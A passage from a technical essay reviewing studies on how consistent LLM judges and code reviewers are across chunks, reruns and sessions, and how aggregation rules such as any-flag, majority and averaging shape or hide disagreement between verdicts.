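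Adeseye and colleagues attribute the omissions in sequential reading to the influence of early chunks. As evidence, they report the share of extracted themes that came from those chunks, which for ChatGPT was 0.22 with sequential reading and 0.07 with parallel reading. If "early" means the first 20% of the chunks, as in their example, an even spread would produce 0.20. By that standard, ChatGPT took only slightly more than an even share of its themes from the early chunks when reading sequentially, and much less than an even share when reading in parallel. LLaMA-1B's sequential figure of 0.32 fits their explanation better.

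The task also suits parallel reading, because Adeseye and colleagues define a valid theme as one that at least one chunk supports by itself. This excludes any theme that emerges only from several chunks together. They also designed the parallel method, so a test by others on a task where the chunks depend on one another would be more informative.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison also favours parallel reading, but the margin is hard to interpret. With Llama-3-70B, a sequential system called Chain-of-Agents averaged 16.0 over nine long-text tasks, compared with 53.8 for LongAgent and 68.7 for LLM×MapReduce, which are both parallel. They attribute the low score to the sequential system's lack of a procedure for handling conflicts. But Chain-of-Agents also scored only 9% at retrieving a hidden passkey, where both parallel systems scored at least 99%. Conflict is an unlikely cause of that failure,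 and it is more likely that the running summary dropped the passkey before the last call.

On summaries, the sequential system beat LongAgent by 10.1 to 2.2. LongAgent groups similar answers and passes on one from each group at random, which may suit short answers better than summaries. So the scores reflect both what each system passes forward and the order in which it reads.

### Classifying a document by its chunks

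One passage can be enough to show that a document mentions something. *Text Chunking for Document Classification for Urban Systems Management* (Rodriguez, Sanan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of task on ten papers about digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a physical system such as a water network. Three OpenAI models judged whether each paper discussed each of 17 characteristics, such as who owns the data. The models read either the whole paper or 500-word chunks, and in the chunked version a paper counted as discussing a characteristic if the model found it in any chunk. The researchers ran each version 15 times and compared the most common verdict with the consensus of three human readers.

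Chunking helped the models correctly identify more of the characteristics that were present. The share rose from 77% to 95% for GPT-4o, from 72% to 95% for o1-mini, and from 83% to 87% for GPT-4o-mini. But chunking apparently made GPT-4o and o1-mini worse at recognizing absent characteristics. With chunks, they recognized only 48% and 45% of these, the lowest rates in the study.

Rodriguez and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in these negative rates. This is weak evidence that the rates are the same, because the human readers marked 86% of the 170 paper-characteristic pairs as present, leaving only about 24 negatives. The imbalance also makes the models' accuracy less impressive. With chunks, GPT-4o was right 87.6% of the time and o1-mini 87.1%, but answering "present" for every pair would have been right 86% of the time.

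The study's figures on repeated runs conflict. For GPT-4o, the average share of runs that matched the most common verdict rose from 74% with whole papers to 88% with chunks, but chance-corrected agreement between runs fell from 0.91 to 0.60. The two whole-paper figures can't both describe the same verdicts, because an average match of 74% means that at most 74% of pairs of runs can agree, and chance-corrected agreement then can't exceed 0.74. The study therefore doesn't show whether chunking made the verdicts steadier.

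A document's classification can also change even when the model's output stays the same. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) had four models read the annual reports of US companies and list economic shocks that had affected each company, such as a financial crisis or a new regulation. Gun stored the responses and applied different rules to them. The table shows the share of 8,987 reports that counted as mentioning a shock, based on the stored responses of one model, Gemma 4 26B.

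| Sections counted | Named events only | Named events and "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 33.7% | 69.0% |
| Risk factors, business description and management's discussion | 45.6% | 89.4% |

The choice of rule reversed the apparent link between shocks and financial distress. Under the narrowest rule, companies with a shock were 3.0 percentage points less likely to show signs of distress, after adjusting for factors such as industry and year. Under the broadest rule, they were 5.3 points more likely.

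Reading more sections can supply missing context. One grocery wholesaler discussed a new accounting law in its risk factors but reported the resulting $1.3 million expense in management's discussion. One model recorded only an "other" shock from the risk factors and identified the law by name only in management's discussion. But finding more shocks doesn't make the records accurate. Two AI judges considered only 25% to 44% of the audited records fully valid, and they accepted "other" records less often than named ones. Gun did not check these audits against human readers.

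Gun's pipeline also checked whether the models' quotations matched the source, and it could discard a whole response over a single failure. In one company's report, 4 of 32 quotations about risks failed the check, so the pipeline also threw out a shock that had passed. When the pipeline accepted each part of a response separately, the share of risk sections with usable shock results from all four models rose from 77.6% to 98.6%. Splitting the text explains little of the original loss, which was 24.5% for substantive sections that fitted into one chunk and 27.8% for those that didn't. Gun treats discarded results as missing, because counting them as "no shock" would turn a faulty quotation about something else into a negative verdict.

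## Reviewing the same code more than once: benchmarks and deployed tools

A model that labels posts returns a verdict on every post it receives. A model that reviews code receives a set of changes or a whole project and returns only a list of findings, or suspected bugs, without a verdict on the rest of the code. If one pass reports a bug and the next doesn't, the second pass may have judged that code harmless, or it may never have considered it. The output looks the same in both cases, so a missing finding is weaker evidence of a changed verdict than a label that goes from "unsafe" to "safe".

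### Fixed questions and open searches

Verdicts on code are fairly steady when the question is fixed. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six current models whether short programs met a written requirement. The models answered 3,341 of the requests twice, and the verdict changed in 88 cases, or 2.6%. Partway through, the software that sent the requests began adding a short prefix, so this figure only approximates how often a verdict changes when the same request is rerun.

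Rejections of code labeled correct were much less consistent. Of 167 such rejections, 28 (17%) became acceptances on the second try. Some of the 167 may have been right, because Farrag later found real defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the benchmarks' labels. One benchmark's test code defined its checks but never ran them.

What a model is asked to produce also affects its verdict. The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when Farrag asked for only a verdict, and 16.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Of 2,537 paired verdicts, 158 flipped from "accept" to "reject" and only 22 flipped the other way, an imbalance that noise alone would not explain. With corrected labels, the increase was smaller, from 3.7% to 5.9%.

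In an open search, the number of findings is another source of variation. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for at least one substantial change in half of them, and the other half had no known issues. One review tool, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 38% of the known issues in pull requests that had one, 24% in those with two, 16% in those with three and 12% in those with four.

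Multiplying each share by the number of issues gives 0.4 to 0.5 issues found per pull request, almost regardless of how many there were. A reviewer that judged every part of the code separately should find more issues when there are more. Pull requests with many issues may also be harder to review, but a model that stops after a few findings would produce this pattern. A later pass could then report the remaining issues, even if the model's judgment of them never changes.

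### Deciding whether two findings are the same

Anyone who compares two passes has to decide which findings refer to the same bug. Two passes may describe one bug in different words, or one may give the line where harmful input enters the program and the other the line where it does damage. A strict rule that requires the same bug type, file and line would count these as two findings, each seen once, which lowers the measured agreement. A loose rule that requires only the same bug type raises the measured agreement. If a project has two bugs of one type and each pass finds a different one, the loose rule counts them as one finding seen twice.

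The matching rule can also change a reviewer's score. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted errors in texts and used software to match each finding to a planted error. A finding needed two points to match, and it got three for giving the same line number, up to four for shared keywords and one for the right type of error. A finding on the right line could therefore count as correct even if its explanation was wrong.

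*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used a newer version of the matching software that handled Korean word endings better and accepted near matches. The F1 score for error detection was 0.376, compared with 0.286 in an earlier experiment with the same review method. Song attributes the difference to the new version, because applying it to the old data gives similar scores.

A language model can do the matching instead. In SWR-Bench, a model reads each review and decides which known issues the review covers. Zeng and colleagues tested this by having three people and three model-based judges match the same 100 reviews. Agreement between any two of the six, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The models matched issues about as consistently as the people did, but people also sometimes disagreed about whether a review had identified an issue.

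*Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), a report by the internet company Cloudflare, treats findings as duplicates if one fix would resolve them. Simple comparisons of text and file paths did not identify duplicates well enough, so the company's software now makes a short list of findings that share files, functions or unusual terms, and a model applies this rule to them. Of 13,841 findings in the company's central system, 5,442 (39%) were duplicates of other findings or of existing tickets.

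### Five identical security scans

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on repeated scans. It comes from Snyk, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Snyk Code, a scanner that analyses code without running it and gives the same output every time. Snyk Code supplied the benchmark's reference set of 44 vulnerabilities in ten small JavaScript applications, so it scores 100% by construction.

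The researchers ran the scanner and five configurations of Claude models on each application five times, for 300 runs in total. The models got the same code and prompt each time. With each configuration counted separately, the models found 158 reference vulnerabilities at least once and 134 of these (85%) in all five runs. They also reported 161 other findings, of which only 22 (14%) appeared in all five runs and 80 (50%) in just one.

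| Configuration | Reference vulnerabilities found | Share in all five runs | Other findings | Share in all five runs | Share in only one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 25 | 100% | 5 | 60% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 High | 26 | 96% | 6 | 50% | 17% |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 35 | 74% | 36 | 17% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 36 | 81% | 60 | 8% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 36 | 81% | 54 | 9% | 46% |

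The configurations with the most consistent findings also reported the fewest. Opus 4.6 Medium repeated every reference vulnerability it found, but it found only 25 of the 44.

The gap between 85% and 14% is partly due to different matching rules. A model got credit for a reference vulnerability if it reported the same type of bug, even in a different file. Other findings counted as the same only if the type, file and line all matched. If a model described the same extra bug five times but gave a different line each time, that would count as five separate findings, each seen once. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that different rules would change the percentages, but they don't report both groups under one rule.

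The 50% figure also understates how repeatable a single scan was, because it gives a bug reported once the same weight as a bug reported five times. The 161 distinct findings appeared 355 times across all runs, and only 80 of those appearances (23%) were findings that never recurred. A finding from one run had a 54% chance of appearing in any other given run. The share of distinct findings seen only once also depends on the number of runs, as the waver fraction does.

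The models more often missed a vulnerability in every run than found it in only some runs. Five configurations and 44 reference vulnerabilities gave 220 possible detections. The models made 134 of them in every run, 24 in some runs and 62 in none. Rerunning a scan would therefore have found few of the reference vulnerabilities that the first run missed. In the largest application, Opus 4.6 High got the same score in all five runs and missed every instance of path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder.

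A finding that appears in every run can still be wrong. All 25 model runs on one application reported SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. But the function only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. All 25 runs also reported SQL injection in another application, where the code did insert an unchecked value into a real query. Tal and colleagues consider this a likely vulnerability that their own scanner missed. The study counts each configuration separately, so these two reports could account for 10 of the 22 extra findings that appeared in all five runs of a configuration.

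### Combining several reviews

SWR-Bench found much less overlap than Snyk's benchmark. Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times, and only 27 known issues appeared in all five reviews. SWR-Bench has about 950 known issues, and 14 of the 16 models tested found 14% to 36% of them in a single review, or roughly 130 to 340. If the overlap test covered the whole benchmark, those 27 issues are only 8% to 20% of what one such review would find.

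The difference between the benchmarks is plausible. Snyk's reference set contains many familiar security flaws in small programs. Most of the issues in SWR-Bench concern maintainability, such as choosing a different approach or adding a test. Human reviewers also disagree about whether such changes are necessary. SWR-Bench also requires a review to identify the actual issue, not just its general type.

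Zeng and colleagues tried to use this variation by running a review tool several times on each pull request and having a model combine the reports into one, keeping the points it judged valid. They tested combinations of 1, 3, 5 and 10 reports. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 rose from 15.3% for an ordinary review to 20.5% with five reports, but only to 21.9% with ten.

With the extra reports, the tool found more issues, but its comments were no more reliable. With ten reports, the share of known issues found rose from 14% to 30%. The F1 score implies that about 17% of the comments were correct, the same as before. Per 1,000 pull requests, the number of comments would rise from about 780 to about 1,700, the number of correct comments would rise from about 130 to about 290, and the number of false alarms would more than double.

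The true share of useful comments may be higher, because the benchmark counts any comment that doesn't match a known issue as wrong, even if it identifies a real bug that the human reviewers missed. The researchers removed pull requests with bugs that developers fixed later, but this method can't catch every missed bug.

Combining reports from a cheaper model can also cost less than using a better one. Five reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about 37% less than one from Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored slightly higher (20.5% against 19.4%). But five reports from Pro scored 23.8%.

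### Reports from companies and users

Companies that run these tools on real projects also report large differences between runs, but they publish fewer details. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), the security firm Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, reports that three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which overlapped only partly. Semgrep repeated the test on two other applications and again got different findings each time.

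The test was small, with three runs on each of three applications and only one class of bug, in which a user can reach another user's data by changing an identifier. The prompt also told the model that someone had already reported several bugs of this kind, which may have encouraged it to keep looking for more. In Semgrep's main experiment, Claude Code reported this bug ten times in the first application and was right each time, but all seven of its reports in one of the other two were false. More findings could mean better coverage in one application and more false alarms in another. Semgrep doesn't say how many findings from the repeated runs were real.

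Semgrep suggests that the agent lost details when it summarized its work to save space in the context window. Two summaries may omit different functions, which could make runs diverge, but Semgrep did not test this explanation. It also notes that many systems that track vulnerabilities assume a bug is fixed when it no longer appears in a scan. If a model misses a bug that is still there, such a system closes the record, then opens a new one when a later scan finds the bug again.

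Cloudflare estimates that one run of its original security prompt finds about half the bugs that several runs find together, and that the bugs one run finds tend to be the simpler ones. It says nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real code base, so it doesn't claim to know what share of them it misses. Repeated runs keep finding new bugs, which suggests that one run finds less than half of all the bugs in the code.

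Cloudflare's later system deals more directly with the ambiguity of missing findings. It divides each project into combinations of code area and type of attack, then creates new tasks for combinations that have had little testing. This gives the company some record of where the models have looked. The system also reruns any search that returns no findings. Some of these searches had ended with a service error that the software treated as a normal, empty answer. Rerunning only empty searches can add findings that the first search missed, but it doesn't check whether a reported bug would appear again.

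Cursor's original Bugbot kept a bug only if at least two of its eight shuffled passes had found it. Kaplan calls this one of the most effective early improvements, but at that stage the company relied on its engineers' informal judgments to evaluate Bugbot. The company report doesn't give the number of bugs that only one pass found, or how many of those were real. Each pass also used a different order, so the effect of order can't be separated from ordinary rerun noise in the votes.

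Later results don't isolate the effect of voting either. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the share of reported bugs that programmers fixed before merging their code rose from 52% to over 70%, and the average number of reports per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Cursor ran 40 major experiments in that period, and the largest gains came when it replaced the fixed passes with an agent. The agent was too cautious at first, so the engineers told it to report anything suspicious. With that change alone, a new review could include a bug that an earlier version had left out.

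A user reported on Cursor's forum, in *Bugbot drip-feeds issues across rounds instead of surfacing all findings at once*, that Bugbot made 16 comments over nine rounds of review on a pull request with 114 changed files. The user says that 12 of the comments were about code that had not changed since the first round, and that these issues "could have been caught" then.

The user's own timeline supports a lower number. The 12 include two comments that Bugbot made in the first round and three repeats of earlier comments, which leaves seven issues that Bugbot first reported late. Still, the first review reported only two of the nine distinct issues that the user traced to the original code.

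The user suspects that Bugbot limits the number of issues per review. A reply on the forum says the behaviour is expected and that later reviews tend to add less serious issues. The SWR-Bench results fit the idea of a limit, since the tool tested there also found about the same number of issues however many there were. But the user changed the code between rounds, so these reviews were not identical reruns, and did not say how many of the comments were correct. A single complaint also can't show how often this happens.

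### Reviewing in a fresh session

People often ask a model to review its work in the same conversation where it produced that work. The context window then contains the original request, earlier drafts and the model's reasoning, any of which could make the model less critical. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether the same model finds more errors in a fresh session that contains only the finished work.

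Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each had five planted errors. The model reviewed every text in the original session, in a fresh session, and a second time in the original session with its first review still visible. Song repeated each condition three times. In the first version of the paper, Song reported that fresh sessions did significantly better than a single same-session review, with an F1 score of 28.6% compared with about 24.5%.

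In October 2026, Song reanalysed the data and no longer found a significant difference. The original test had used only the first run, which was by far the best one for fresh sessions.

| Type of review | F1, run 1 | F1, run 2 | F1, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, first review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

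Song excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Those findings may not have been the model's actual output. Without that run, the averages were 28.6% for fresh sessions and 27.1% for the same session (p = 0.26). With it, the difference would have been significant (p = 0.043).

A difference of 1.5 points is also small compared with the 9-point effect of changing the matching software. The corrected result doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh reviews were in English, but the software compared their wording with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some of their correct findings. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, so even a clear difference might not be due to the rest of the conversation alone.

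Fresh-session reviews still scored higher on average than second reviews in the original session (28.6% against 21.7%), although the two tied in the third run. This supports starting a new session for a second review, but not the broader claim that a fresh-session review beats a single review in the original session.

The fresh reviews varied considerably, finding 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors in three runs. On average, when two runs reviewed the same text, both found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. If the two runs found the same number of errors, that overlap would mean each found about two-thirds of the errors the other did.

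Adding a review by a second model may catch more errors than running the same model twice. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 errors (42.7%) between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews and found a lead of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

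### More rounds, more false alarms

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song tested whether a second round helps when every review has its own session. In the main version, the first reviewer asked questions, a separate session answered them, and a second reviewer received the text with the questions and answers. Another version added a second review that received no information from the first. Each text had five planted errors, and the table gives averages per text.

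| Reviews | Errors found | False alarms | Duplicates | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| Two, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| Two independent reviews | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

The second round with questions and answers raised the share of errors found from 53% to 61%, but it also increased false alarms by 62%. Some of the new findings were criticisms of the answers instead of the text. Telling the reviewer not to do this helped only slightly in a pilot.

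Song concludes that one round is best and that a second reviewer invents problems because the easy ones are gone. That explanation doesn't fit the independent reviews, which had the most false alarms, because there the second reviewer didn't know about the first and was under no pressure to find something new. Combining the two lists is enough to explain most of the increase, since each review produces its own false alarms.

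The scoring also makes the independent reviews look worse than they would in practice, because it counts duplicates as incorrect findings, while tools such as Bugbot and Cloudflare's system merge them. Without duplicates, the averages in the table give an F1 of about 0.41 for one review and 0.35 for two independent ones, which roughly halves the gap. Some findings counted as false alarms may also be real errors that nobody planted.

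Zeng and colleagues got a better result from repeated reviews than Song did, possibly because a model combined and filtered the reports. The comparison doesn't prove this, since their tests used different material and matched findings differently. Song's result is evidence against keeping every finding from both reviews, not against repeating a review.

### When the rest of the program changes the verdict

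Some disagreement between passes is justified because they read different parts of the program. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, give an example from a function whose developers had fixed a real vulnerability. The fixed version calls another function, erealloc, to get more memory and then writes to it. GPT-4o saw only the first function and warned that erealloc might fail and return a null pointer, which would make the next line unsafe. But erealloc stops the program if it fails, so the next line would not run after a failure.

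An agent that opens the file containing erealloc on one pass but not on the next could reach different verdicts even if its judgment is consistent. To identify the cause, a developer would need a record of which files the agent read on each pass, not just the final list of findings.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a fixed one. When the models saw only the function, about 50% to 55% of their vulnerability reports were correct, which is close to chance. With the relevant surrounding code and a new scoring method, the figure approached 80% for the two largest models. Even the best models still missed about half the vulnerabilities.

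Context alone doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the scoring also changed. The old scoring counted any warning about a fixed function as a false alarm, while the new scoring counted only warnings about the original vulnerability. If a model reported a different problem, the software prompted it to ignore that problem and try again. The researchers also used their knowledge of each vulnerability to select the surrounding code and mark the relevant lines, which a reviewer couldn't do in an ordinary review.

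A model given more context won't necessarily use it. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false alarms about how code functions and attributed 48 to a failure to understand the surrounding code. In one case, the tool warned that a value might have the wrong type, although the same set of changes ensured that the type was correct.

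## What aggregation rules hide and reveal

Software that splits a text into chunks, or reviews the same code several times, has to combine several verdicts into one result. The aggregation rule determines that result and whether anyone can tell afterwards that the verdicts disagreed.

### Six rules applied to the same verdicts

Suppose a judge scores an item from 0 to 1 in each of three passes, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a flag. The table shows what six common rules return for four sets of scores.

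| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | What the result reveals about agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Clear | "Clear" means all passes agreed |
| All must agree | Flag | Clear | Clear | Clear | "Flag" means all passes agreed |
| Majority | Flag | Flag | Clear | Clear | Nothing |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A low score means all passes agreed |
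| Mean | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.10 | The vote share, but only for yes-or-no verdicts |
| Synthesis written by a model | Text | Text | Text | Text | Whatever the text mentions |

The mean keeps the most information, but it is ambiguous when the verdicts are scores. Three passes that each give 0.63 have about the same mean as passes that give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so the mean can't distinguish consistent uncertainty from confident scores that contradict each other.

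A synthesis could report the disagreement in full, for example by saying that two of three passes found a bug and quoting the third. It could also omit the disagreement, even if the model noticed it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied a similar task. Judges read evidence about a factual claim and could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. The instructions described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it. On 150 claims whose correct label was "conflicting", a panel of three judges still returned a one-sided verdict 28 times (18.7%).

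Xu also tested four newer judges individually. In a fresh context, two of them identified the evidence as two-sided for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had given a one-sided verdict. The exact rates depend on the data set's labels, which nobody has independently confirmed. Xu's panel used a majority rule, so two votes for "refutes" would override one for "conflicting", and the result would not show the dissenting vote.

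### Counting chunks and windows

Under an any-flag rule, false alarms accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability f, and its verdicts on n chunks are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the false-alarm rate is 1% per chunk, a rule that flags a text when any chunk is flagged has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33% chance of flagging a harmless text of 40 chunks. A majority rule would almost never flag this text, but it would also clear a text with one harmful chunk and 39 harmless ones.

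Real verdicts are not independent, so the formula usually overstates the growth. In the *LongGuard* experiments, which split texts into 64-word chunks, false alarms occurred on 31% of harmless texts with 16 chunks and 75% of those with 512. If verdicts were independent and the rate per chunk were constant, the second figure would have been almost 100%. Both figures are averages over six classifiers, and a strict classifier can contribute many more of the false alarms than a lenient one.

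A medical example shows how much information an any-flag rule can lose. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an AI-written clinical note omits something from the consultation. One method extracted about 62 facts from the transcript, checked whether each was in the note, and flagged the note unless every fact was fully covered. It flagged 98.7% of the notes that had no planted error. If the checks were independent, a failure rate of just under 7% per fact would produce this result. Many of the failures were not mistakes, since a good note leaves out unimportant details.

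The individual checks were still informative. When Fox and colleagues replaced the any-flag rule with a threshold on the overall score, the same checks caught 20.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged 10.0% of the sound ones. The best design that judged the whole note at once caught 8.3%, with 6.5% false alarms. A more careful version of the individual checks, which removed weak facts from the list and graded the rest by severity, caught 24.6% with 2.7% false alarms. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the data, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic, but most of the original method's failure still came from the any-flag rule.

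Overlapping windows create a different problem, because they give some items more chances to be flagged than others. Suppose a classifier has a 70% chance of flagging a particular harmful sentence in any window that contains it, and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a particular harmless one.

| Item | In one window | In two windows, any-flag | In two windows, both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence | 70% | 91% | 49% |
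| Harmless sentence | 5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |

The 91% is 1 − 0.3², and the 49% is 0.7². With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, text near the beginning and end of a document lies in one window and the rest lies in two. Under the any-flag rule, the same harmful sentence has a 70% chance of detection on the first page and a 91% chance in the middle. The harmless sentence is almost twice as likely to cause a false alarm in the middle. These figures again assume that the two verdicts are independent. If they always agreed, the second window would not change the rates, so real rates will often lie between these extremes.

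### Separating noise from context

When verdicts on an item vary, part of the variation is rerun noise within each context and part comes from differences between contexts. A standard result in statistics separates the two. Count a flag as 1 and a clear verdict as 0, and let p be the probability of a flag in a given context. Let p̄ be the average of p over several equally common contexts. The variance of all the verdicts together is p̄(1 − p̄), or p̄ − p̄². Subtracting the average of p² and adding it back gives

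p̄ − p̄² = (p̄ − average of p²) + (average of p² − p̄²)

The first bracket is the average of p(1 − p), which is the noise within contexts. The second is the variance of p itself, which is the difference between contexts:

total variance = average variance within contexts + variance between contexts

Take an item that a judge flags with probability 0.9 in context A and 0.3 in context B. The average is 0.6.

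| Part | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Within contexts | (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 2 | 0.15 |
| Between contexts | (0.3² + 0.3²) / 2 | 0.09 |

Noise accounts for five-eighths of the variance and context for three-eighths. This split matches the flip rates defined earlier. Two calls in different contexts disagree 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. Two calls in the same context disagree 18% of the time in A and 42% in B, an average of 30%. The difference between 66% and 30% is 36 percentage points, which equals (0.9 − 0.3)², or four times the variance between the two contexts.

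A developer who sees this inconsistency might call the judge several times in each context and take the majority. The next table shows how often two such majorities disagree.

| Calls per majority | Both in A | Both in B | One in A, one in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 42% | 66% |
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 77% |
| 11 | less than 0.1% | 14% | 92% |

Taking the majority of repeated calls makes the verdict steadier within each context but increases the disagreement between contexts. With 11 calls, the number Yagubyan needed for majorities to settle, the item is almost always flagged in A and usually cleared in B. Someone who saw only one of these contexts would conclude that the judge is reliable.

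The remedy is to change the context between calls. If software averages m calls in each of n contexts drawn at random from a large set, then

variance of the average = between-context variance / n + within-context variance / (n × m)

If half the contexts resemble A and half resemble B, averaging 12 calls in one context leaves a variance of 0.09 + 0.15/12 = 0.103. Averaging one call from each of 12 contexts leaves 0.24/12 = 0.02, about a fifth as much. This second average estimates how the judge treats the item across contexts, which is useful if the contexts are irrelevant. If some contain information that the judge needs, they should count for more.

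Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the same method to essay-style scoring, with prompt wordings and models in place of contexts. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the arithmetic but aren't evidence about real judges. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, at about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when differences between prompts and models counted as error. Five runs with the same model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

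Reruns also miss most of the variation in measurements of real judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges scored the same answers. The standard deviation of an answer's scores was 0.043 to 0.054 across ten runs of one judge, depending on the measure, and 0.100 to 0.221 across different judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, altering the prompt changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance alone would for the median 2026 language-model judge, averaged over twelve tests of bias.

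An average over many items can also hide noise. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that one judge's agreement with the reference labels on 3,771 records varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures, and treats this as an upper limit on the variation between runs. Individual verdicts could change more often than that, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If 10% of the verdicts flipped at random, with each flip equally likely to raise or lower agreement, overall agreement would typically move by only about half a point. The same paper found that a different prompt format lowered agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and tested model, but the effect did not generalize to a second.

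### Majorities that contradict each other

When a verdict depends on several smaller judgments, the result can depend on when the software takes the vote. Suppose three passes examine a possible vulnerability. The code is vulnerable if an attacker can control a certain value and the program uses that value without checking it.

| | Attacker controls the value | Program doesn't check it | Vulnerable |
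|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Pass 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each pass is logically consistent, but the majority judgments, taken together, are not. Most passes agree with each condition, yet most conclude that the code is safe. This is the discursive dilemma. In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) traces its modern study to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on court decisions. The paper gives the example of three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable.

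The conflict can be even greater under an any-flag rule, which flags a document if any of its chunks is flagged. If three passes each flag a different chunk, all three flag the document. But no chunk gets more than one vote, so a majority vote on each chunk clears them all. A code reviewer that keeps only bugs with at least two votes, as Cursor's first Bugbot did, could likewise report nothing even though every pass flagged a bug.

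Grandi proved that majority voting can't cause such a contradiction when the logical rules connecting the answers can be written as conditions that each involve at most two answers. For example, "Anything labelled a threat is also labelled unsafe" involves two answers, and majority voting preserves it because every pass that votes for "threat" also votes for "unsafe". The rule for the vulnerability connects three answers, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

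Adding passes doesn't necessarily make a contradiction less likely. Liu and Xia (2021) proved in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* that, under mild conditions, the worst-case chance of a contradiction is zero, shrinks towards zero as voters are added, or stays above a fixed level. Which of these happens depends on how the judgments are distributed.

In the vulnerability example, adding passes can make a contradiction between the majority votes less likely or more likely. Suppose each pass independently answers "yes" to each condition with probability 0.8. Both answers are then "yes" in 64% of passes, so a large number of passes will normally produce a majority for "vulnerable". The chance of a contradiction falls from about 10% with three passes to 0.2% with 101. If the probability is 0.65 instead, both answers are "yes" in only 42% of passes. With many passes, the majority votes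 will then usually accept each condition but reject the conclusion, and the chance of this contradiction rises from 13% with three passes to about 94% with 101.

A developer can avoid an inconsistent report by voting only on the conditions and deriving the conclusion from them, or by voting only on the conclusion. In the three-pass example, the first method reports a vulnerability and the second doesn't. If the software stores only the final answer, nobody can tell that the answer depended on the method.

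### Votes with the same errors

The usual argument for a majority rule comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far language models fall short of this ideal.

Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the most common choice of 100 human annotators. Kohli then measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. With k judges and an average correlation of r between their errors,

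effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The judges' votes all count in full if the average correlation between them (r) is 0, but together count as only one vote if r is 1. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

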